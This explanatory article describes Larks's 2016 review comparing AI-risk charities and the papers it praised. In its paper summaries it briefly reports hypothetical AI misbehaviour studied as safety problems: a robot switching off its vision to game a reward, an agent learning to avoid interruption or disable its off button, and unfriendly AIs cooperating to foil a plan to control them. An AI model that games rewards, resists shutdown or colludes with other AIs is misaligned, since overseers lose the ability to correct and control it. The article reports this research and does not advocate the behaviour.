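# Larks's 2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison

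## What the review was and whom it was for

The *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* is a long essay that Larks, a pseudonymous user, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 December 2016. Larks had read a year of research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In the essay, Larks compares what each research group produced with what it spent, then decides where to donate. It was the first of six annual reviews. The Forum is for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar or per hour. Several other members posted accounts of their own giving for the year in the weeks around the essay's publication.

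"AI risk" in the essay means the danger that advanced AI causes human extinction or some comparable permanent loss, known in the field as an existential risk. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that this danger is real. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summarizes him as arguing that AI could pass quickly from human ability to something far beyond it, and could become an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests. One of his illustrations is a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. Such a machine could understand what people want and still pursue exactly the flawed goal its designers gave it. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since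 renamed Coefficient Giving, thought the argument highly speculative but plausible enough to prepare for.

### The donor's problem

For most of the 2000s, someone who took this argument seriously had very few places to donate. By 2016 there were at least nine groups to consider, most of them less than four years old. Spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2015 to about $3.3 million, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016.

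Somebody with a few thousand dollars to give cannot pay staff to investigate a research group for months, as a large funder can, and the research was hard to judge from outside. Even Open Philanthropy admitted that it found the work of the field's oldest charity hard to assess, partly because few people had the right background. Donors to global health charities could turn to GiveWell, which compares such charities and recommends a handful, and Larks hoped to do something similar for AI risk. Other people had evaluated single organisations, but Larks had seen nobody try to compare them, and wished someone better placed would do it.

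### The organisations

The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. For years its staff mainly wrote and organised events about AI risk. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, chiefly "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason, learn and decide. In May 2016 it announced a second programme, closer to the machine learning that most AI researchers practise.

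The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom led at Oxford University, was founded in 2005. Its researchers worked on technical safety, strategy and other threats to civilisation, such as engineered diseases. FHI reported that it grew by a third in 2016. MIRI and FHI were the two groups with enough published work on AI risk for a donor to examine at length.

Three smaller groups also studied strategy and policy. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which covered many kinds of disaster on a very small budget. The Global Priorities Project (GPP), in Oxford, advised governments and wrote policy research. By late 2016 it had become part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. AI Impacts started in 2014, had loose ties to MIRI, and worked on questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy gave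 it a grant in December 2016, the month Larks published the essay.

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, announced it in late 2012. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, helped start CSER and then, in 2014, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI did outreach among AI researchers and gave out research grants, for which Elon Musk had donated $10 million.

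The newest organizations had the most money. OpenAI, a research company that Musk and Sam Altman backed, began in 2015 with reported pledges of $1 billion. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy and others. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, led it.

These groups overlapped a good deal. GPP and FHI shared offices and authors, and FHI was among CHAI's funders. A donor who wanted a disinterested opinion on one of them would often end up asking someone connected to it or to a rival, and this affected both of the evaluations Larks found.

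### Two earlier evaluations

On 6 September 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest MIRI had received up to then. Open Philanthropy explained the decision at length because it expected other donors to want a frank assessment.

The investigation had been thorough. MIRI put forward five agent foundations results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to prove or refute. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme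 officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and whether it was relevant to safety at all. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research they might fund. They likened the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They declined to give $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. They still gave $500,000, because they doubted their own technical judgement, credited MIRI with describing early on the problem of giving an AI the right values, had some hope for its machine learning programme, and took into account the time its people had put into the review.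 Any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year seemed defensible to them, and they chose one that would signal their attitude accurately.

Larks called this verdict somewhat equivocal. Larks also found the disclosures "painful to read", since one would hope that analysts and their subjects did not live in the same house or date coworkers. The more serious fault from a donor's point of view was that the review did not compare a gift to MIRI with a gift to any other organisation. That is accurate, although Open Philanthropy did rank MIRI's agenda below other lines of research and size the grant to resemble what it expected to give to strong academics. A funder with enough money for every promising group can decide separately whether and how much to give each one, but small donors have to choose between groups, and the review would not help them choose between MIRI and FHI.

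Its evidence was also soon out of date. The fifth result, on "logical induction", was unpublished when the reviewers were working, so none of the outside academics read it. MIRI released the finished paper on 12 September, six days after announcing the grant, so Larks could take it into account. A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years.

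In the other, more personal piece, *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt explained on 30 November why he was giving to MIRI for the first time. He had previously thought it more urgent to build an academic field around AI safety than to pursue MIRI's abstract questions. Now that field was growing fast, and in his view it lacked people more than money. MIRI had a supply of recruits and had recently missed its fundraising target, so extra money there would probably lead to extra work within the year. He guessed, with little confidence, that this consideration favoured MIRI over other technical safety work by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone allocating money instead of labour. He was not convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, would solve the problem, and he wanted several to go forward at once. He found the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly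 unfair", because much of MIRI's contribution was to state problems precisely enough for anyone to work on them.

Larks complained that Cotton-Barratt had said little about the alternatives to MIRI and could not choose the most obvious one, FHI. Cotton-Barratt was a research fellow there, and Larks thought it would have been improper for him to donate to his own employer. He would have passed over FHI whatever he thought of it, so his gift to MIRI was almost no evidence of which was better. Cotton-Barratt had written that he preferred MIRI to any other direct technical work he knew of, and he briefly considered groups that train or advise future researchers. But he also wanted to stop giving to organisations he worked with closely, and he did not compare MIRI's research with FHI's.

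In the comments on Larks's post, Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, made an argument that counts against his whole undertaking. She borrowed the historian Thomas Kuhn's idea of a field that has not yet settled on its basic framework. In such a field, she argued, even good research can go for years without outsiders agreeing on its value. She concluded that funders' evaluations are unreliable and that researchers do best with secure money and freedom to follow their own sense of what is promising. If she was right, donors who reward visible results may steer researchers towards whatever is easiest to explain. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed, but he defended pressure to write clearly because, in his experience, trying to explain foundational ideas often exposes the gaps in them. Larks did not discuss Salamon's argument, but he took the opposite side, since he wanted donors to hold research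 groups to account for their output. Salamon's seat on MIRI's board gave her an obvious interest in her conclusion, though that does not refute the argument.

Open Philanthropy published a third source of advice, its staff's suggestions for individual donors, at about the same time as Larks's essay and too late for Larks to discuss. A reader linked to the suggestions under the essay on the day they came out. Dewey recommended both MIRI and FHI. His colleague Nick Beckstead, who had once worked at FHI, ranked MIRI first and FHI second for AI risk because he saw a larger funding gap at MIRI, but he ranked only those two and gave only a sentence or so of explanation. The staff described their reasons as brief and informal, and did not expect them to persuade anyone who did not already trust the person giving them. Dewey also advised donors not to treat his employer's grants as decisive evidence,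 since he thought a field this uncertain needed many people making up their own minds.

### The document

Larks wrote for people who had already decided to support work on AI risk, and did not ask whether their money would do more good elsewhere. Larks mainly reviewed published papers and gave much less attention to blog posts, public outreach and conferences, acknowledging this choice and attributing it to the size of the task. The review covers roughly the calendar year 2016, plus December 2015 to make up for the December 2016 papers that had not yet appeared. Several of the groups also studied nuclear war, pandemics or food supply after a disaster. Larks mostly did not evaluate that work and told donors who cared about it to give those groups extra credit.

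Larks follows the earlier evaluations with some general remarks on how to judge research and charities. The review then covers the organisations one by one, first those that do technical work and then those that concentrate on strategy or outreach. A short section discusses important papers from outside these organisations. The conclusion gives the donation decision in a simple cipher and is followed by a list of questions that Larks thought researchers had neglected.

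The bibliography has 67 entries but 66 separate works, because "Inductive Coherence" and "Uniform Coherence" are the later and earlier titles of the same paper. A few entries are older background, such as Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to develop. Others seem only distantly related to AI risk, such as papers on differential privacy, on counting the solutions of logical formulas and on robots that describe their journeys in words. These are probably included because FLI grants funded them, since Larks reported reading more than 26 papers that FLI supported. Larks did not necessarily read every work listed, and admitted to not having read one of them, a report on global catastrophic risks that GPP helped to produce.

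After publication, on 14 December, Larks corrected some typos and added a section on AI Impacts. The original title gave the year as 2017, which a puzzled reader pointed out in the comments. The Forum now lists the essay under 2016.

Before posting, Larks sent drafts to MIRI, FHI, FLI, GPP, CSER and GCRI. CSER was too busy with its annual conference to respond. Larks also thanked Greg Lewis, Alex Flint and Jess Riedel for helping to review the text. Open Philanthropy had likewise let MIRI read its review before publication. Sharing a draft lets its subjects correct mistakes. It may also make a critic gentler, though Larks still published some pointed criticism of groups that had seen the draft.

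Larks also disclosed ties to the field: an internship at MIRI under its old name, very brief volunteering at Giving What We Can (the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that encourages people to pledge a share of their income), an unsuccessful or abandoned job application to FHI, and friendships at many of the organisations under review. None of these was a current job or a shared house, but the internship and the application connected Larks to the two groups that mattered most in the comparison. Because Larks wrote under a pseudonym, readers had to take the list on trust.

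## How it turned a year's papers into a judgement of each organisation

Larks collected a large number of papers on existential risk and judged what each one contributed and whether somebody else would have written it anyway. Most had several authors, often at different institutions, so Larks had to decide which organisation deserved the credit. Larks then compared each organisation's credited work with its budget, and finally made a rougher judgement about what it would do with more money.

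Larks did not use a single scale to judge what papers contributed. Larks could value a strategy paper for new insight into how AI development might unfold, and a technical paper for progress on a problem such as how a machine should act when it is unsure what is morally right. The essay includes comments on the papers and a short list of the best, but no scores, so a reader who disagrees with Larks about a paper cannot recalculate the verdict on an organisation.

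Replaceability is the likelihood that the same work would have appeared anyway. It matters because a donation achieves only what would not have happened without it. Larks mainly asked whether AI researchers with no particular concern for safety would have produced the paper. MIRI's agent foundations work did very well on this test, since few people outside MIRI would have attempted it, even among those worried about AI. Its new machine learning programme did worse, because ordinary machine learning researchers could do that work. Larks admitted that they mostly had not, which greatly weakens the criticism, since work is replaceable only if others would actually do it.

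The test can also mislead in the other direction, since other researchers may be avoiding a line of research because it is not worth pursuing. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the approach behind most recent progress in AI, led to AI that transforms society within 20 years. The value of a donation depends on how useful the research is as well as on whether others would do it anyway, and Larks had much less evidence about usefulness.

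Larks applied the same reasoning to people. Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, credited the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, with at least one researcher whom MIRI would not otherwise have hired. But MIRI also said that a lack of money limited its hiring. Larks pointed out that without this recruit, MIRI would presumably have hired the next candidate sooner.

### From average to marginal

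Dividing an organisation's output by its budget gives its average cost-effectiveness. A donor needs the marginal figure, which is what the next dollar would add. Suppose two groups each spend $1 million a year and produce papers of equal value. The first produces ten, at $100,000 each, and the second produces five, at $200,000 each. The first is twice as cost-effective on average. But perhaps it has already hired everyone it wants, and another $400,000 would yield only one more paper. The second has a researcher who loses half of every week to fundraising, and $50,000 would free enough time for an extra paper. The donor should then give to the second group, despite its worse average.

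Larks planned to estimate the average first and then look for reasons why the marginal figure might be higher or lower. One was existing wealth. OpenAI and CHAI had so much money that a small gift seemed unlikely to change what they did. Another was funging, where a donation only leads another funder to give less. The Centre for Effective Altruism could respond to a gift for its Global Priorities Project by moving its own money elsewhere. It used to guard against this, in part, by dividing its unrestricted donations in the same proportions as the restricted ones. It had since dropped that policy, and Larks could not see how a donor could ensure that the project gained. Asking the organisations was little help, since none of those that Larks asked to review the draft suggested that it did not want more donations.

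The average was less reliable than it looks. Larks counted only research on AI risk but compared it with each group's whole budget. FHI and GCRI also studied other disasters, so their AI research appeared more expensive than it was, whereas MIRI worked only on AI risk. One year is also a short sample. Larks hoped that output did not vary much from year to year, but wrote in the next edition that 2017 looked like a "down year" for MIRI if one counted only published papers.

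### The analyst's model

Larks compared the job to GiveWell's and, more loosely, to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. GiveWell can estimate the years of life that a charity adds, and an analyst can count profits and find out within months whether a forecast was right. Nobody can measure how far a paper lowers the chance of human extinction, and even if humanity survives, we may never know which research helped. Larks accepted that this left a great deal to judgement, and hoped to have more time in a second edition to work out how papers reduce risk. Without such a model in 2016, Larks could identify a group that produced good papers cheaply, but had no way to weigh a theorem against sound advice to a government.

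Larks took some standards of conduct for the organisations from finance. Larks wanted each one to publish a short document every December with its goals for the coming year, an assessment of how it had done on the previous year's goals, and a table of income, spending and staff numbers. Company executives travel to meet their investors, and Larks proposed a cheaper version in which senior researchers who were already in cities such as New York or London would hold informal meetings for donors.

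Larks also considered financial controls, and mentioned that an ex-employee had stolen from MIRI in 2009, though MIRI had apparently recovered the money. But Larks doubted that such evidence was much use, because whether Larks knew of a past scandal depended mainly on how familiar the organisation was, and then on its age. Penalising organisations for known scandals would therefore be unfair to the ones Larks knew best.

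Reputation seemed more important to Larks. These groups have to persuade many people to take a strange-sounding danger seriously, and outsiders do not separate a leader's work from their private conduct. Larks therefore wanted policies to stop senior staff from airing controversial political opinions in public. The essay mentions at least two major publicity disasters in effective altruism without naming them, and a commenter asked what they were.

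### Judging organisations

A donor who admired MIRI's paper on logical induction could send money directly to Scott Garrabrant, its first author. Larks preferred to judge organisations because it helps to keep them accountable. Larks also argued that if only the researchers' skill matters, it makes little difference which organisation gets the money, as long as broadly the same people end up with jobs. If organisations differ in whom they hire, hiring well is part of what makes one better than another, so the donor still has to judge organisations.

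An organisation's past papers are a poor guide to its future if the people who wrote them have left. Jan Leike, the lead author of one of the papers Larks most admired that year, had since joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with an affiliation at FHI. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, left MIRI in 2017. Larks later began asking organisations about arrivals and departures. In the 2021 edition, Larks worried that backing individuals instead leads to overfunding people who talk well or who know the donor socially, and noted that small donors find it hard to pay a researcher directly.

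Judging groups by past output favours established ones. Larks thought this tolerable because several of the new groups had enough money for a few years of work, after which donors would have something to examine. If the initial money could not produce a record, a little more was unlikely to help. Larks acknowledged that it might, since $6 million could be enough to hire a critical mass of talented people when $5.9 million was not, which would make the last $100,000 worth far more than the average. But to exploit such a threshold, a donor must know roughly where it lies and that the group is just short of it, and an outsider reading papers is unlikely to know this. Larks made a better argument in the next edition, which was that research groups should raise money as young companies do, first from people who know them closely and then from the public once they have accounts to show.

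That does little to help a young group without rich supporters. A commenter who had worked with GCRI's staff through FHI and CSER wrote that GCRI had never had the chance to show what it could do with a larger and more secure budget. Part of the value of a donation to GCRI would be finding out whether it could grow, and Larks's ratio of output to spending doesn't include that value.

Larks was pessimistic about growth in very small organisations. They have few coordination problems, and their founders are often willing to work for little or nothing, but these advantages disappear as a group expands. Larger organisations have already lost them. Larks therefore preferred "either very small or relatively large organisations", with an exception for rescuing a small one from collapse. This does not follow as written, because if tiny groups lose the most by growing, a donor should be slow to fund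 their growth and should help mainly to keep them alive. Larks may have meant that a very small group is a good buy as long as it stays very small, and that the expensive stage is between very small and large, but the essay has no data either way.

Larks also disagreed with Open Philanthropy about whose work to read. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for papers by newer staff because its grant would pay for more people like them. It also wanted to avoid older papers that might include collaborations with Paul Christiano, one of its own advisers. Larks feared that this could hide a decline in the founders' output. Investors worry about companies that "buy growth" to cover up weakness in their main business, and a research group might similarly hire productive newcomers while its founders slow down. Suppose a recruit writes two good papers a year and the founders, under less pressure, write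 one fewer. The group gains only one paper a year, but an evaluator who reads only the recruit's work would count two.

The reasoning is sound, but how much it matters depends on how often founders slack off when help arrives. Larks thought this explained why several effective altruist organisations had grown without a matching increase in output, but did not name them, and a commenter asked which they were. The danger did not seem great at the two leading groups, MIRI and FHI, because Larks believed that people other than the founders had produced each group's best work of the year. Larks also passed over an advantage of Open Philanthropy's practice, which is that Open Philanthropy tries to measure marginal output directly, while a donor who assesses the whole organisation gets an average and must then adjust it by guesswork.

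### Which papers count, and whose they are

Larks valued mathematical papers most. They are hard to fake, which makes them a credible sign of quality to donors and mainstream machine learning researchers. A new theorem also rarely makes an old one useless, and later work can build on both, whereas a new overview of what newcomers should work on is more likely to replace the previous one. Larks thought strategy papers had their place but were not enough on their own.

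Larks's own reading that year fits this ranking badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Larks called arguably the best paper of 2016, was an overview. A year later Larks was pleased to count about 95 papers that took up its call. The point about replacement is fair once a field has several good overviews, but the first one to reach mainstream researchers can lead to many technical results before another replaces it. A strategy paper by GCRI's Seth Baum, about how to discuss AI safety without alienating the people whose cooperation it needs, also significantly influenced Larks's thinking.

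To divide credit for joint work, Larks started from the usual academic convention that the first author did most of it and the others much less. (Some fields, such as economics, list authors alphabetically.) MIRI therefore got only partial credit for the Leike paper, because Leike had been at the Australian National University and only his co-authors were at MIRI. When an author belonged to both a university and an existential-risk group, Larks credited the group. Larks used judgement for authors with two existential-risk groups, assigning Stuart Armstrong to FHI instead of MIRI.

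This rule can make an organisation look more cost-effective than it is. If a university pays a researcher's salary and the existential-risk group contributes little more than its name, the group is credited with the paper but not charged for the salary. The discount for outside co-authors can undervalue an organisation's work, as Larks recognised, because working with outsiders may be a good way to enlarge the field. Larks called FHI's collaboration with a DeepMind researcher "incredibly valuable", but the discount makes a shared paper count for less than one written entirely in-house. Some joint work by FHI and the Global Priorities Project appears in full under both organisations.

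### The argument about public policy

Larks concentrated on papers partly because they are easier to measure. In the next edition he gave a second reason, that progress would have to come from persuading AI researchers, and the 2016 essay already contained the argument for this. AI risk is what economists call an externality, a cost that developers impose on everyone else. The standard remedies are to tax the harmful activity or make those who cause damage pay for it, and because extinction is irreversible there is even a case for outright regulation. But Larks had come to think that pursuing this was a mistake.

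Larks argued that governments generally make policy on technical subjects in consultation with outside experts and interest groups, so they will do nothing useful about AI until leading AI researchers agree on the need. Larks thought that campaigning for regulation before then makes agreement less likely. Officials and researchers may group the campaigners with ignorant opponents of genetically modified food, and the subject may split into hostile camps as climate change did. Researchers who come to see safety law as a burden to endure or evade will be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the law itself may not work. Nuclear power was the only field Larks could think of whose scientists were fairly content with punitive safety rules, and many of the people who first raised the alarm there were scientists. Larks concluded that the expected effect of policy outreach to the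 general population was probably harmful.

Some evidence supported the worry about alienating researchers. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's communication about the problem of giving an AI the right values had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. But that evidence concerned tone and professional standing, and it does not show that every public campaign would have the same effect. Larks also treated lobbying governments and informing the public as though they carried the same risks. Larks's account of how policy is made explicitly excluded issues on which the public has strong views. If AI became one of those issues, politicians might act without waiting for the experts to agree.

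A commenter replied that the argument made more sense for someone who thought the world was already on or close to a winning path. The commenter was more pessimistic and so preferred to take larger risks for a larger reward. This can be right even if outreach does harm on average. For example, if the world's readiness for advanced AI were scored from 0 to 100, and survival required at least 50, a campaign equally likely to add 15 points or subtract 25 would lower readiness by 5 points on average. If readiness started at 60, the campaign would turn certain survival into an even chance, but if it started at 40, the campaign would turn certain failure into an even chance. An optimist should therefore reject the campaign and a pessimist should support it, even if they agree about its effects. The commenter also disagreed about how to succeed, and expected that it would require a good part of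 the population to have a decent understanding of the danger.

MIRI later adopted a position close to the commenter's. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that its new top priority was broad public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would learn to make advanced AI safe in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most powerful systems for a very long time. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up several new teams to carry out the strategy.

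*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills before the US Congress in December 2026. All would create a regulator able to block dangerous models, and one would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None had become law. In September, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that pressure on Congress was mounting but that lawmakers agreed on little. Larks had feared this kind of conflict, although mainly one that set AI researchers against regulation. AI is now hard to describe as a technical subject about which the public has no strong feelings, so Larks's account of policymaking no longer fits it well. It is still unclear whether public campaigning has made useful regulation more likely.

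### Work that the method misses

Larks concentrated on published papers and so missed much of what some groups did. Larks first meant to judge the Future of Life Institute by the research its grants had paid for, but decided partway through that its main achievement was building agreement among AI researchers. Many leading figures had signed its open letter on AI, which a White House report later cited. Larks thought the institute had plausibly helped to make AI safety respectable, but could not tell how much it had helped. GCRI had claimed to be good at dealing with industry and government, but Larks could not check this from outside. Larks chose not to comment on the Center for Applied Rationality and two other groups that support the field indirectly.

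The method also missed unfinished work. Larks was disappointed that CSER had existed for several years without putting any research on its website, and encouraged it to publish papers before they had finished peer review. A CSER staff member replied under the next edition that the centre's first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015. CSER had therefore been doing research for about a year when Larks judged it, and new staff in an unfamiliar field could hardly have got papers through peer review by then.

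The mathematics was the main limit on Larks's ability to judge the papers. Larks admitted to not really following one of MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty, and gave little time to another partly because MIRI regarded it as superseded. Larks was no longer sure of understanding the aim of FHI's work on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, but trusted its direction because the researchers seemed to have a coherent programme. In 2021 Larks acknowledged that papers written mainly in prose were much easier for a non-expert to evaluate, even though the technical ones were worth more.

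Specialists also had trouble judging the work. Open Philanthropy found only one suitable outside reviewer for a MIRI paper on machine-checked proofs. That reviewer thought it technically impressive, whereas most of the other work struck reviewers as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. This gave MIRI an excuse in advance for a bad review. But if the prediction was correct, Larks, who had less expert help than Open Philanthropy, could not have told from the papers alone how much progress MIRI had made.

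## What it concluded about the papers, the organisations and where to give

Larks named five pieces of research as the most valuable of 2016. Three were mathematical papers from MIRI, one of which had an outside lead author. The other two dealt with accidents that ordinary machine learning systems might cause.

### Accidents in machine learning

Larks's favourite paper was an overview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). It defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The designers might give the robot the wrong goal. If rewarded only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way, and if rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. Or the designers might know what they want but be unable to check its behaviour often enough. The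 robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask about every object it finds. Even with the right goal, it could do damage while learning, for instance by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket, or it could carry office habits onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

The obvious remedies often fail. If the designers penalise any change to the room, the robot will try to stop other people changing things too. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing could cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

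Larks liked "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" because mainstream researchers could start work on its problems at once. The paper deliberately leaves out superintelligence, on the grounds that it makes the discussion needlessly speculative. This suited Larks, who believed that safety depended on winning over AI researchers. Larks credited the paper inconsistently, first citing it as an example of OpenAI's good work and later describing it as coming from none of the organisations under review. Three of its six authors were at Google Brain and one, John Schulman, was at OpenAI.

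Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* studies the narrower problem of how shutting a machine down affects what it learns. Suppose a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot learns that trips outside often bring no reward, so it stays in and sorts boxes, even though its owners wanted it to favour carrying them in. A cleverer machine might learn to disable its off button.

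Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choices, and to have the robot learn as if it would never be interrupted again. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning evaluates an action by the best move available afterwards, so it makes no difference if a human then forces a worse one. A similar method called Sarsa uses the move that actually follows, even if a human forced it, so the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple modification to Sarsa fixes this.

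Larks thought such work might provide more time to solve the larger problem of giving an AI the right goals, but doubted that it would stop an AI from predicting an interruption and trying to prevent it. Orseau and Armstrong addressed this doubt with a proof that even an idealised agent could learn not to resist. But their definition of safety concerns long-run behaviour and allows interruptions to distort what the agent does before then.

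### Machines that reason about themselves

Much of MIRI's work that year was about self-reference, or how to model an agent clever enough to think about itself and other agents that are thinking about it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, approached this through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

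Critch supposed that the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough. One would expect them to find no proof and defect, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, without giving hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

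Both cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem in logic, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if a short enough proof of S exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. By the theorem, S is therefore provable. The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, so a real program might stop searching before it found one. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. The programs also do not have to be identical, whereas earlier programs of this kind would defect against a copy with one altered comment.

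Larks called this "a cool and substantive result" and thought it would help in understanding self-improving AI systems, since these must reason about more powerful successors. Larks also warned that a plan to get useful work out of several unfriendly AIs could go wrong if the AIs can cooperate in this way. But the theorem covers only programs that decide by searching for proofs, which today's neural networks do not do. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes a different logical basis for agents that reason about themselves, and leaves open whether they would cooperate.

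### Logical induction

Larks later said that *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) was a significant part of the reason for endorsing MIRI. The paper tackled logical uncertainty, the problem on which Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's earlier work unimpressive. Logical uncertainty is the kind you can resolve by calculating, without any new information about the world, such as not knowing whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. To find out how a coin landed, by contrast, you have to look at it.

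Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit, because of its rule that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who follows the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same holds for every other mathematical truth, so the reasoner would have to know all of mathematics already.

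Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this standard with one based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders, which are computer programs, look for mistakes in the prices. For example, suppose nobody has run a certain program, and shares in "it outputs 3" and "it outputs 4" both cost 60 cents. A trader that sells one of each collects $1.20 and never has to pay out more than $1, because the two statements cannot both be true. If the reasoner made the same mistake with one program after another, the trader's profits would grow forever.

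A reasoner counts as a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. An efficient trader's strategy runs in polynomial time, which limits how fast the computing it needs grows with the size of the problem. This is a weaker version of an old test of rationality, which says that nobody should be able to construct a set of bets that you are certain to lose. The old test is too strict for any real reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than you do can beat you. Garrabrant and colleagues limited the bookmaker's computing power and proved that an algorithm can pass this weaker test.

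The algorithm relies on every trader having some prices at which it would not trade. Over time, it combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it sets prices at which this combined trader would not trade.

Several results follow from the rule about profits. A logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if it has no quick way to calculate the digit. If a mathematician keeps making conjectures that turn out to be provable, it learns to give new ones a high probability long before it can check them. It can also handle statements about itself, such as "on day n, this statement's price will be below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and the share is underpriced, but at 50 cents or more the statement is false and the share is worthless. The price ends up extremely close to 50 cents,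 and no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, Garrabrant had been trying to combine the ability to recognise logical relationships (for example, that a program cannot output both 3 and 4) with the ability to recognise statistical patterns (such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π). MIRI already had simple algorithms for each, but they seemed incompatible.

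Larks found the paper "very impressive". Researchers could now prove things about an agent with limited reasoning power before anyone built one, and Larks hoped this would favour more transparent kinds of AI. MIRI gave an example of how the paper might help with safety. An AI that learns what people want by watching them should not conclude from a bad chess move that the player wanted to lose. To avoid that mistake, it needs a model of someone who has not worked out all the consequences of the move.

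The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its guarantees mostly concern its long-run behaviour, and it has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues described it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A reader could admire the paper and still doubt that MIRI's mathematics would ever affect a real AI system.

### A grain of truth

Logical induction concerns one reasoner, while *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) concerns several that learn about each other. An agent can learn how another behaves only if it gave that behaviour some probability at the start. Game theorists call this initial probability a grain of truth. But an agent's best response to the strategies it has considered may be a strategy that none of the agents considered.

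In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated many times, each player might expect the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response is then another strategy of the same type, so each player's beliefs allow for what the other will do. If the players also consider "tit for tat" possible, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they expect. Before 2016, researchers knew how to avoid this problem only in small examples.

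Leike and colleagues used an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what a program is likely to output, even if the program consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then give the other. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely. The researchers used the oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow and the best responses to those strategies. Larks thought this useful because advanced AI systems will have to reason about one another.

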